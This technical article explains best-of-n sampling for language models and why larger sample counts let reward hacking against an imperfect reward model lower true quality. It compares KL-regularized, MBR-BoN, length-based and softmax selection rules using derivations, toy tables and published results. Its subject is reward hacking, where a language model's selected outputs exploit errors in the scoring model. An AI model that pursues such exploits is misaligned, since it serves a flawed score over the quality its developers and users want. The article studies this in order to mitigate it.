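# Regularized, soft and pessimistic best-of-n sampling against reward hacking

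## Best-of-n selection and why more samples can lower quality

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes n separate responses to the same prompt, a second model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Best-of-n is also useful in training. For example, Llama 2's developers fine-tuned it on responses that best-of-n had selected (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*).

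Developers usually train the scoring model, called a reward model, on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Annotators mark the response they prefer in each pair, and training adjusts the scores until score differences predict those choices. The standard version, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains for statisticians, assumes that an annotator prefers the first response with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first score minus the second. Because the data are limited and annotators disagree, the scores only approximate what people want, and some bad responses get high scores. Choosing responses by score can then raise the score while quality stalls or falls, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimization.

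### The procedure and how to judge it

A policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy, π_ref, is the language model that generates all the candidates. Each response y has two rewards. The proxy reward r̂(y) is the reward model's score, which is the only information used to select a response. The true reward r(y) is the quality we actually want, such as whether a proof is correct or whether a reader finds the answer helpful. For a fixed prompt, best-of-n works as follows.

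1. Draw n responses independently from π_ref.
2. Compute the proxy reward of each.
3. Return the response with the highest proxy reward, breaking ties at random.

Only the order of the scores matters. Doubling every score leaves the choice unchanged.

There are two common ways to judge the result. One is expected true reward, J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(y)], the average quality of what a policy π returns. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare this average with that of some good target policy and call the shortfall regret:

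Regret = J(π_target) − J(π).

The other is win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons that a response from π wins against a response y′ from a comparison policy, with ties counting half:

W(π) = P(r(y) > r(y′)) + ½ · P(r(y) = r(y′)).

Regret in win rate is W(π_target) − W(π). Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, favour this second measure for open-ended tasks. In these tasks annotators only compare responses, so nobody observes a numerical true reward, and one may not exist. The choice of measure matters because a rare, very bad response can greatly lower the average reward but counts as only one lost comparison in the win rate.

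The win rate also depends on which reward is used to compare responses. Suppose we use the proxy to compare the selected response with a single fresh draw from the reference policy. Each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to score highest, so without ties the selected one wins with probability n/(n+1). Beirami and colleagues show that this is an upper bound on the win rate in general. A reward model that assigned random scores would also reach it, so a high win rate under the proxy is no evidence of quality.

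### How far selection strays from the model

The density ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) measures how much selection raises or lowers the probability of a response y. A ratio of 5 means that the selection rule returns y five times as often as a single draw from π_ref would.

Under best-of-n, no density ratio exceeds n, because the procedure must draw y to return it, and the chance of drawing y at least once in n draws is at most n · π_ref(y). Beirami and colleagues also give the exact probability when no two responses tie. Let F(y) be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Then best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ. The first term is the chance that all n draws score no higher than y, and the second is the chance that they all score strictly lower.

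The cap on the ratio also limits how much selection can magnify the reward model's errors. If the proxy is off by 0.01 on average over the model's normal output, it is off by at most 0.01 · n on average over the responses best-of-n returns. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this bound is only 0.04 for n = 4, but for n = 1,000 it is 10, which is useless because the error can never exceed 1.

Two summary measures turn the whole set of ratios into one number. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the new policy:

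KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

The chi-squared divergence squares the ratio's distance from 1 and averages over the reference policy:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ · E_{y∼π_ref}[(π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²].

The factor ½ follows Huang and colleagues. Sriraman and Block leave it out, so their values are twice as large.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n, with natural logarithms. If we rank all possible responses by score, the rank u of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n ranks has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the ratio of the two densities because a single draw has density 1. The average logarithm of this ratio is log n + (n−1) · E[log u]. For the highest of n ranks, E[log u] is −1/n, which gives the formula.

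The calculation assumes that each individual response has negligible probability. Many papers nonetheless quoted the formula as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, until Beirami and colleagues disproved that. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. For any n, best-of-n can at most return the better response every time, which doubles its probability from 1/2 to 1. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is usually close for long texts, because each one is very improbable.

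The chi-squared divergence grows much faster with n than the KL bound. Going from 10 samples to 1,000 raises the KL bound from 1.4 to 5.9. The same ranking argument gives a chi-squared divergence of ½ · (n²/(2n−1) − 1), roughly n/4, which rises from 2.1 to about 250. The difference arises because chi-squared squares the probability ratios, while KL takes their logarithms and so gives extreme ratios much less weight. A reward model's mistakes do the most harm where these ratios are extreme, and several of the rules designed to replace best-of-n rely on that fact.

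Coverage applies the density ratio to the policy one would like to have:

C(π_target) = E_{y∼π_target}[π_target(y)/π_ref(y)].

Despite the name, a low coverage value is better, because it means that the reference policy already produces the target's responses fairly often. For example, if the target only returns responses from a set that makes up 4% of the model's output, and keeps their relative frequencies the same, its coverage value is 1/0.04 = 25. Selection can only return responses that the model generates, so the central premise of such methods, according to *Best-of-Tails* (2026), is that the reference policy gives good responses a non-negligible probability. Coverage (C) and chi-squared divergence can be computed from each other, since χ² = ½ · (C − 1) for any policy.

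### A toy example

Suppose that for some prompt the reference policy produces four types of response.

| Type | Probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Good | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Excellent | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Exploit | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Suppose a reward model correctly scores 99% of a language model's responses but gives the top score to the other 1%, which are worthless. This error is hard to find with spot checks, because a tester who inspected 100 random responses would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the worthless ones.

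Best-of-n returns a non-exploit only if none of the n draws is an exploit, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. Similar reasoning for the other types gives an expected true reward of 0.8·0.99ⁿ − 0.2·0.95ⁿ − 0.4·0.7ⁿ. The win rates below compare the true reward of the best-of-n output with that of a single draw from the reference policy.

| n | Chance of excellent | Chance of exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | Win rate |
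|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.332 | 0.322 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.259 | 0.077 | 0.660 | 0.582 | 0.781 |
| 12 | 0.346 | 0.114 | 0.709 | 0.595 | 0.784 |
| 32 | 0.531 | 0.275 | 0.816 | 0.541 | 0.684 |
| 100 | 0.360 | 0.634 | 0.926 | 0.292 | 0.361 |

Expected true reward peaks at n = 12, and by n = 100 it is lower than for a single random draw. Expected proxy reward rises throughout this range, so an engineer who monitored only the proxy would have no reason to stop increasing n.

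The sample count n determines both how good a response the search can find and how far selection may stray from the reference policy, which Huang and colleagues describe as "dual, but opposing, roles". In the toy example, it takes 25 draws on average to find one excellent response, but 25 draws have a 22% chance of containing at least one exploit, and best-of-n selects an exploit if one is present. A smaller n lowers the chance of drawing an exploit but also the chance of drawing an excellent response. Measured against a target that always returns an excellent response, regret is 0.20 at the best n and 0.51 at n = 100.

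The benefits of increasing n also grow slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) considers a case where true rewards follow a normal distribution and the selector knows them perfectly. In that case, the best of n responses is at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. The actual figure is about 1.5 for n = 10 and 3.2 for n = 1,000, while the cap on the density ratio grows a hundredfold over the same range. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n is still close to optimal for win rate when n is well chosen. Huang and colleagues bound its regret in expected reward by one term that shrinks with n and another that grows like √n.

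The toy example shows how selection rules work, but it is not evidence for ranking them because its numbers are arbitrary. A rarer exploit would move the peak to a larger n, and an exploit with a true reward of 0.9 would remove the decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true reward can change as selection strengthens: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Experiments are needed to determine which of these occurs with real models.

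### Early measurements of the decline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how quality changes with n. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantities they needed, so they used a strong reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, to stand in for the true reward. It labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. As n grew, the gold reward rose and then fell. The curve d·(α − β·d) fitted the results well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. It peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose this form from runs with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it in a run with n up to 60,000.

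Gao and colleagues also considered why the gold reward should fall rather than level off. Suppose the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, both following bell curves. Some responses would then be selected for lucky noise, but the gold reward would still rise with the proxy, so a decline needs some other kind of error. They mainly suspected responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The exploit in the toy example is an error of this kind.

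A year later Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found a decline at much smaller n. They built a simulator in which prompted language models stand in for human annotators, and they flipped a share of the preference labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. With no flipped labels, the win rate of best-of-n kept rising as n grew. With 25% flipped, it peaked at around n = 16. Of the rates they tried (0, 17.5, 25 and 35%), 25% was the lowest that produced a decline. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, note that real annotators disagree at about this rate. In their experiments, quality fell beyond n = 32 when the proxy had little training data.

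The effect of the flipped labels is consistent with the argument that independent noise cannot cause a decline, because noise in the training data becomes a fixed error in the reward model. The model will probably overrate the same sort of response every time one comes up, and a larger n makes such a response more likely to come up.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, n up to 8,192, and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward at any n grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that rate holds, doubling the achievable gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power. Developers who want more from an existing reward model therefore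 have good reason to consider the selection rule instead.

### What a selection rule can change

One of four ways to intervene against reward hacking is to add a distance penalty, so that an unusual response needs a higher score to be selected. Jinnai and colleagues do this by rewarding each candidate for its similarity to the other samples. Another way is to randomize the choice. Aouad and colleagues also test a rule in which each candidate's chance of selection grows exponentially with its score, so a lower-scoring candidate can still be selected over one that exploits the reward model.

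A rule can also cap the density ratio at a level that does not depend on n. Sriraman and Block choose at random among the responses whose scores fall in a fixed top fraction, so extra samples improve the estimate of where that fraction begins without shifting selection toward more extreme scores. The remaining option, known as pessimism, is to lower the score wherever the reward model is likely to be wrong. Liu and colleagues describe the general form, which subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from the proxy reward before choosing a response.

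Randomizing and capping can work from the scores alone. They don't distinguish exploits from excellent responses, but they protect quality by limiting how often the highest-scoring response is selected. A distance penalty or a lowered score uses additional information about the response, and it helps only if that information identifies exploits.

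## Penalizing responses that are unlike the other samples

Regularized best-of-n still draws n responses and scores them, but it subtracts a penalty from each score before comparing them:

ŷ = arg max over the n samples of [ r̂(y) − β · D(π_y, π_ref) ].

Here π_y is the policy that always returns y, D is a measure of distance between two policies, and the penalty strength β sets the tradeoff between proxy reward and closeness to the reference policy. With β = 0, the rule is ordinary best-of-n. The penalty comes from reinforcement learning, where developers who train a language model against a reward model usually maximize the expected proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence. Jinnai and colleagues applied the penalty to selection and tried two choices of D.

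The scale of the scores matters here, unlike in ordinary best-of-n, because doubling every score halves the relative weight of the penalty. A value of β that works well for one reward model may therefore work poorly for another.

### The KL version

Taking D to be the KL divergence gives a very simple rule. The policy π_y puts all its probability on one response, so the average log density ratio has a single term, log(1/π_ref(y)), and the objective becomes

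r̂(y) + β · log π_ref(y).

Each response gets a bonus, weighted by β, for being probable under the language model. When β is very large, the reward no longer affects the choice, and the rule returns the most probable of the n samples.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, explain that adding such a bonus to the reward in the KL-penalized training objective has the same effect as lowering the temperature of the reference policy. Lowering the temperature means raising every probability to a power above 1 and rescaling. As the temperature approaches zero, only the model's most likely output remains. In selection, the candidates are already drawn from π_ref, so probable responses appear more often, and the bonus counts their probability a second time.

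Jinnai and colleagues found that the KL version did not improve on best-of-n in most cases, and that any gains were marginal. One reason is that the KL values are so large. For 128 responses sampled from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a question about actors who started on Broadway, they ranged from 627 to 5,870, with a standard deviation of 1,039. If proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, then even at β = 0.0001 the penalty differs by 0.52 between those extremes, enough to overturn most differences in reward.

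Much of this spread probably comes from differences in response length. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or word fragments), so it shrinks as the response gets longer. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) measured correlations of −0.85 to −0.92 between length and probability on three datasets in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*. The correlation between probability and the gold reward was only −0.22 to 0.09. The KL bonus therefore mostly rewards short responses and carries almost no information about quality.

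Another problem is that the KL divergence treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as unrelated responses, although they mean the same thing. An answer with thousands of possible phrasings may be very typical of the model even if each phrasing has a tiny probability.

Jinnai and colleagues also object that the number of samples needed to estimate a KL divergence reliably grows exponentially with the divergence. This objection is weaker here, because anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute log π_ref(y) exactly.

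### Similarity in place of probability

Jinnai and colleagues' main proposal, MBR-BoN, measures distance by meaning instead. It builds on minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which has long been used in machine translation and needs no reward model. MBR decoding treats each of the n samples as equally likely to be the right answer and returns the one most similar to all of them on average. MBR-BoN combines this average similarity with the proxy reward.

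1. Draw n responses from π_ref and compute the proxy reward of each.
2. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that a small language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. For each pair of responses, compute the similarity U(y, y′), which is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction.
4. Average each response's similarity to all n samples, itself included, to get s(y).
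5. Return the response with the highest r̂(y) + β · s(y).

A very large β turns this into plain MBR decoding.

The bonus is equivalent to a penalty on the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If we picture probability as piles of sand, this is the lowest cost of reshaping one set of piles into another, where moving sand costs its amount times the distance it travels. Finding the cheapest plan is usually an optimization problem in its own right. But π_y has only one pile, at y, and the samples form n piles of size 1/n, so the only possible plan is to carry 1/n from y to each sample. If the distance between two responses is 1 − U, the cost is

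W(y) = (1/n) · Σⱼ (1 − U(y, yⱼ)) = 1 − s(y).

Subtracting β · W(y) from the proxy reward r̂(y) gives r̂(y) + β · s(y) − β. The final −β is the same for every response, so it does not affect which one is chosen.

This proof shows what the bonus measures, but it doesn't establish anything about true reward. The penalty also doesn't limit how far selection can move the output distribution from the model's. As n grows, s(y) converges to the average similarity between y and the model's outputs, so MBR-BoN becomes best-of-n with r̂ + β · s as the score, and density ratios can still approach n. The method therefore helps only if the combined score overrates fewer bad responses than the proxy alone.

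Comparing all pairs takes time that grows with the square of n. There are 8,128 pairs for n = 128 and more than half a million for n = 1,024. On a single GPU, Jinnai and colleagues needed 134 seconds to generate the samples for n = 128 and 2 seconds to compute the similarities, so the comparisons hardly mattered at that size. Cosine similarity also makes it possible to avoid comparing all pairs. If we rescale all embeddings to length 1, each cosine is a dot product, and a response's average dot product with the samples equals its dot product with their average embedding. Computing that average and comparing each response with it takes time proportional to n. Similarity measures that must process both texts together still require comparing every pair.

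### A worked example

Suppose four responses to a prompt have proxy rewards of 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.90. The first three resemble one another, with similarities of 0.9 (first and second), 0.8 (first and third) and 0.9 (second and third). The fourth has a similarity of only 0.2 to each of them. Counting its similarity of 1 to itself, the second response has an average similarity of (0.9 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.2)/4 = 0.75.

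| Response | Proxy reward | Average similarity | Total at β = 0.5 | Total at β = 1 | Total at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.913 | 1.275 | 2.725 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.750 | 0.975 | 1.350 | **2.850** |
| Third | 0.65 | 0.725 | 1.013 | **1.375** | 2.825 |
| Fourth | 0.90 | 0.400 | **1.100** | 1.300 | 2.100 |

The outlier's proxy reward is 0.25 higher than the third response's and its similarity is 0.325 lower, so it wins when β is below 0.25/0.325, or about 0.77. Between 0.77 and 2, the third response wins. Above 2, the second response wins because it is the most central, despite its lower proxy reward. The first response never wins because the third is equally central and has a higher proxy reward.

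### When the outlier is the best answer

Whether the penalty helps in this example depends on whether the fourth response deserves its high score. If the other three scores are correct and the fourth response is worthless, setting β to 1 raises the true reward from 0 to 0.65. If the fourth score is also correct, the same setting lowers the true reward from 0.90 to 0.65. The penalty therefore raises the average true reward if such an outlier is worthless more than 28% of the time, so choosing β requires guessing how often high-scoring outliers are exploits.

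Some evidence suggests that exploits tend to be outliers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) examined responses to prompts from 15 datasets, using four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the internal representations of a specially designed reward model, reward-hacked responses consistently lay far from the original model's output, while normal responses from models after reinforcement learning stayed close to it. This supports the idea of penalizing unusual responses, but the result may not carry over to best-of-n, which chooses only among the original model's own samples, whereas reinforcement learning can push a model towards text that the original would almost never produce. A general-purpose embedding may also miss differences that are present in a reward model's internal representation.

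On hard problems the best answer may well be the unusual one. If most attempts at a proof share a mistake, a correct proof that takes a different route looks like an outlier, and the bonus favours the proofs with the mistake. The bonus will have little effect if the correct proof differs only in one sign, because its embedding will be almost the same as the others'. *Best-of-Tails* argues more broadly that regularized rules can stifle the search for rare, very good responses, and that selection should favour the highest scores more aggressively when few responses score near the maximum. Its experiments cover softmax and chi-squared rules but not MBR-BoN, so they don't show how often the similarity bonus discards a good answer.

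The opposite failure occurs when an exploit is common. If a model adds flattery to a third of its answers and the reward model overrates flattery, those answers resemble one another and may earn a high similarity bonus as well as an inflated reward.

In the toy example from the previous section, the exploit scored 0.2 more than an excellent response, which scored 0.2 more than a good one. With β = 1, MBR-BoN ranks the excellent response first only if its average similarity is more than 0.2 above the exploit's and less than 0.2 below the good response's.

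### Tests of MBR-BoN

Jinnai and colleagues tested the method on 805 prompts from AlpacaFarm and 2,000 from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's dataset with separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. They sampled up to 128 responses per prompt from the Mistral model and from Dolly, a 3-billion-parameter model. Three open reward models, SHP-Large, SHP-XL and OASST, served as proxies, and a stronger one, Eurus, was the gold reward model. On AlpacaFarm, the proxies agreed only weakly with Eurus, with rank correlations of 0.32, 0.39 and 0.40, where 1 would mean identical orderings.

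MBR-BoN achieved a higher gold reward than both best-of-n and MBR decoding in most settings, with a lower proxy reward than best-of-n, as would be expected if it reduces reward hacking. The researchers also used it to choose the preferred responses in training data for direct preference optimization, which fine-tunes a language model on pairs of better and worse responses. The resulting models scored higher than models trained on best-of-n choices, whether the judge was Eurus or GPT-4o. The study had no human evaluation.

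To set β, they ran the method on 1,000 development prompts and kept the value with the highest gold reward at n = 128. The chosen values ranged from 0.05 to 20:

| Dataset | SHP-Large | SHP-XL | OASST |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Helpfulness | 0.05 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Harmlessness | 2 | 2 | 20 |

Much of the difference between columns probably comes from the scale of the scores. The value of 20 was also the largest tested, so the best β for OASST may be higher. A later analysis found that about 10 development prompts were enough to get close to the best β and to beat best-of-n. Those prompts still need true rewards, so a user without a gold reward model would need people to judge the responses that each β selects.

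The best β also depends on how good the proxy is, which can't be judged from its scores alone. When Jinnai and colleagues used SHP-Large as the proxy and SHP-XL as the gold model, the rank correlation between the two was 0.66, the best β was close to zero, and MBR-BoN had little or no advantage. When they kept the same proxy but used OASST or another reward model, PairRM, as the gold model, the correlation fell to 0.29 or 0.20 and the best β was between 0.1 and 1. In a separate experiment with proxies they trained themselves, MBR-BoN merely matched best-of-n once the proxy had 4,000 clean training examples.

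### Comparison with the other penalties

Ichihara and colleagues compared several penalties in a similar setup, with the Mistral model, 128 samples per prompt and Eurus as the gold reward model. They added PairRM and the stronger RM-Mistral-7B as proxies. They also added a third rule based only on length. The table gives each method's percentage win rate against best-of-n. "Correlation" is the proxy's rank correlation with Eurus, and "Random" is a single random sample.

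| Dataset | Proxy | Correlation | Random | KL | MBR-BoN | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | OASST | 0.39 | 20.5 | 47.7 | 50.6 | 52.0 |
| | SHP-Large | 0.29 | 30.3 | 26.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| | SHP-XL | 0.35 | 29.4 | 26.2 | 49.0 | 50.2 |
| | PairRM | 0.33 | 27.1 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 50.1 |
| | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 3.0 | 48.6 | 49.9 | 50.8 |
| Harmlessness | OASST | 0.37 | 26.7 | 48.2 | 52.1 | 52.2 |
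| | SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7 | 46.9 | 62.2 | 54.8 |
| | SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3 | 40.4 | 57.1 | 54.2 |
| | PairRM | 0.36 | 28.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 7.1 | 47.4 | 49.9 | 51.6 |
| Helpfulness | OASST | 0.39 | 23.6 | 44.9 | 52.5 | 52.7 |
| | SHP-Large | 0.38 | 23.7 | 19.9 | 52.4 | 49.9 |
| | SHP-XL | 0.50 | 15.1 | 13.9 | 50.1 | 50.8 |
| | PairRM | 0.34 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
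| | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.8 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 50.2 |

The KL version never beat best-of-n. With the two SHP proxies, it did worse than a random sample on every dataset. Tuning chose the smallest available β, 0.0001, in all 15 cases, so the penalty worked best at its weakest setting.

MBR-BoN won more than half of its comparisons in 10 of the 15 cases, but its median win rate was only 50.2%, too close to 50% to mean much. If every comparison had a clear winner, the standard error would be about 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Frequent ties make the actual standard error smaller, but the published win rates have no error bars.

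The two large gains, 62.2% and 57.1%, came on the harmlessness prompts with the SHP proxies, whose scores were almost unrelated to the gold reward. With SHP-Large, even a random sample beat best-of-n. Plain MBR decoding, which ignores the proxy, won 57.4% there. Much of the gain therefore came from relying less on a bad reward model. With RM-Mistral-7B, the most accurate proxy, MBR-BoN gained nothing.

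MBR decoding also had a higher win rate than a random sample in all 15 cases, so central responses appear to be better than average, at least by Eurus's scores. MBR-BoN may therefore help not only by keeping the choice near the reference policy, but also because similarity to the other samples is a second, weak measure of quality. The log-probability bonus lacks this advantage.

Ichihara and colleagues also tested a randomized version of the Wasserstein rule. It is equivalent to drawing one of the n samples at random and switching to another if the gain in proxy reward exceeds β times the distance between them. In the worked example with β = 0.35, the rule would switch to the fourth response if it drew the first or second, and would keep the third or fourth if it drew either of those, so it would return the outlier three times out of four.

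They prove a worst-case result for this version, similar to one for the KL penalty. If the proxy's errors on any two responses differ by at most β times the distance between the responses, this version maximizes the smallest possible improvement over the reference policy. The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which cosine distance sometimes violates, and the researchers did not check whether real reward models satisfy the condition on errors. In the experiments, this version performed almost the same as best-of-n, with win rates of 49.5 to 51.2%. A randomized KL version lost in every case, with win rates of 1.4 to 42.3%.

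### What a simple length rule reveals

The length rule returns the response with the highest

r̂(y) − β/|y|,

where |y| is the number of tokens. Its penalty falls on short responses. With β = 20, a response of 20 tokens loses 1 point, one of 100 tokens loses 0.2 and one of 200 tokens loses 0.1, so the rule mainly screens out very short answers.

Ichihara and colleagues designed it to counteract the preference for short text they had found in the language model. They derive it by taking the distance from a distribution that favours short responses and adding it to the reward instead of subtracting it. Formally, this pushes selection away from a crude approximation of the reference policy, whereas regularized best-of-n is supposed to keep selection close to the reference policy.

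It nevertheless did about as well as MBR-BoN. It beat best-of-n in 12 of the 15 cases, with a median win rate of 50.8%, and its results varied little with β. The rule tended to help when, among the candidates the proxy rated highly, longer responses had higher gold rewards. For the five responses that OASST scored highest, the correlation between length and gold reward was 0.24 to 0.28, and the rule won 52.0 to 52.7% of comparisons. For SHP-Large on helpfulness, the correlation was −0.04 and the rule won 49.9%. PairRM was an exception, with positive correlations but almost no gain. The researchers suspected they had not tried large enough values of β.

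A token count doesn't measure whether a response is typical in meaning, so the length rule's success suggests that a good part of the modest gains in these experiments comes from correcting specific biases in the proxies, which here underrate longer answers relative to Eurus. Closeness to the reference policy may matter less than the theory implies. The main exception is the very weak SHP proxies on harmlessness, where MBR-BoN did clearly better than the length rule.

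It is also unclear whether the length rule improves answers or only matches how Eurus scores them. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often prefer longer answers because they contain more detail, so a preference for length is not necessarily an error. With other reward models, however, the usual concern is that they give length too much weight. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the rank correlation between length and score on a standard benchmark was 0.37 for one 8-billion-parameter reward model and 0.27 for another. If such a model already overrates long answers, subtracting β/|y| would make the problem worse.

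Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty on long responses. The responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a test with only those questions would not have shown the harm. The same could happen in best-of-n selection, because a rule that corrects for length still favours whatever else the proxy overrates. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any such correction on at least two reference policies, under best-of-n or further training, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

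## Choosing at random with softmax weights

Soft best-of-n leaves the scores unchanged but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring response. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) defines it in three steps.

1. Draw n responses independently from π_ref.
2. Compute the proxy reward of each.
3. Return response yᵢ with probability e^(r̂(yᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ e^(r̂(yⱼ)/τ).

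The temperature τ sets how much a higher score counts. If one candidate scores d more than another, the rule is e^(d/τ) times as likely to return it. At τ = 0.2, a lead of 0.2 makes a candidate 2.7 times as likely, and a lead of 0.6 makes it 20 times as likely. As τ approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n. When τ is very large, the rule returns a random candidate, which is equivalent to a single draw from π_ref. For the four responses in the previous section's example, with scores of 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.90, the rule returns the high-scoring outlier 59% of the time at τ = 0.2.

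Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) point out in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that choosing with softmax weights is equivalent to adding τ times a random number to each score and returning the response with the highest total. The random numbers are drawn from the Gumbel distribution, whose standard deviation is about 1.28. At τ = 0.2, the noise therefore has a standard deviation of 0.26, which is larger than the gap of 0.2 between an exploit and an excellent response in the toy example.

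As with the penalties, the right τ depends on the scale of the scores. If the scores range over 10 points instead of 1, τ must be ten times as large.

### The tilted policy

If τ stays fixed while n grows, the output distribution approaches

π_τ(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r̂(y)/τ) / Z, where Z = E_{y∼π_ref}[e^(r̂(y)/τ)].

This is the tilted policy, which soft best-of-n approaches as n grows. If e^(r̂(y)/τ) is the weight of y, soft best-of-n returns y with probability exactly π_ref(y) times the weight of y times E[1/A], where A is the average weight of n candidates that include y. With many candidates, A is close to Z, so this probability is close to the tilted policy's π_ref(y) e^(r̂(y)/τ) / Z.

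The tilted policy also maximizes the KL-penalized training objective,

E_{y∼π}[r̂(y)] − τ · KL(π‖π_ref).

Substituting the definition of π_τ turns this objective into τ · log Z − τ · KL(π‖π_τ). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero when π = π_τ and negative otherwise, so the tilted policy is the unique best choice. The temperature τ is therefore the same quantity as the penalty strength β.

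The KL version of regularized best-of-n starts from the same objective but is restricted to policies that always return one response, which produces a bonus for probable text. Allowing the policy to spread its probability over several responses removes that bonus. The candidates are already sampled from π_ref, so their frequencies account for the factor π_ref(y), and the softmax weights depend only on the scores.

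This distinction affects how to interpret the tests by Ichihara and colleagues, in which a randomized KL rule lost to best-of-n every time and did worse than a single random sample in 10 of 15 cases. The second result is hard to explain if the rule only softened a mostly useful score. Their formula chooses a distribution over the n samples, with the language model's probabilities as the reference. If they applied it literally, it would count those probabilities twice and favour short responses, as the KL bonus did. The poor results are therefore weak evidence against soft best-of-n.

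Rejection sampling can draw from the tilted policy exactly, but the number of samples it needs can grow exponentially as τ falls. Soft best-of-n approximates the policy with a fixed number of samples, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* approximates it by randomizing the number of samples.

### How many samples the approximation needs

For proxy rewards between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues prove that

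KL(π_τ‖π_{n,τ}) ≤ sinh²(1/(2τ)) / n,

where π_{n,τ} is the output distribution of soft best-of-n and sinh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. At τ = 0.2 the bound is 0.37 for n = 100 and 0.037 for n = 1,000. By a standard inequality, a KL divergence of 0.037 means that the two policies' probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.14.

The bound loosens quickly as the temperature falls. Bringing it down to 0.1 takes 14 samples at τ = 0.5, about 370 at τ = 0.2, 55,000 at τ = 0.1 and 1.2 billion at τ = 0.05. It follows that the KL divergence is at most ε whenever τ is at least 1/log(1 + 4nε). For ε = 0.1, a temperature of 0.27 is enough with n = 100, and 0.17 is enough with n = 1,000. Best-of-n itself, where τ = 0, has no such guarantee.

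These figures assume the worst-case distribution of scores. A tighter form of the same theorem bounds the KL divergence by log(1 + (C − 1)/n), where C is the coverage of the tilted policy. The approximation is good once n is well above C. In the toy example, C is 4.0 at τ = 0.2, so the bound for n = 100 is 0.03 instead of 0.37.

The approximation probably improves faster than the theorem's rate of 1/n, which Verdun and colleagues present as the best possible. In a small example, two responses are equally likely and one has three times the weight of the other, so the tilted policy returns the better one 75% of the time. Soft best-of-n returns it 62.5% of the time for n = 2, 69.4% for n = 4 and 72.4% for n = 8. The KL divergence falls from 0.035 to 0.0077 to 0.0017, by more than a factor of four for each doubling of n, which fits a rate of 1/n².

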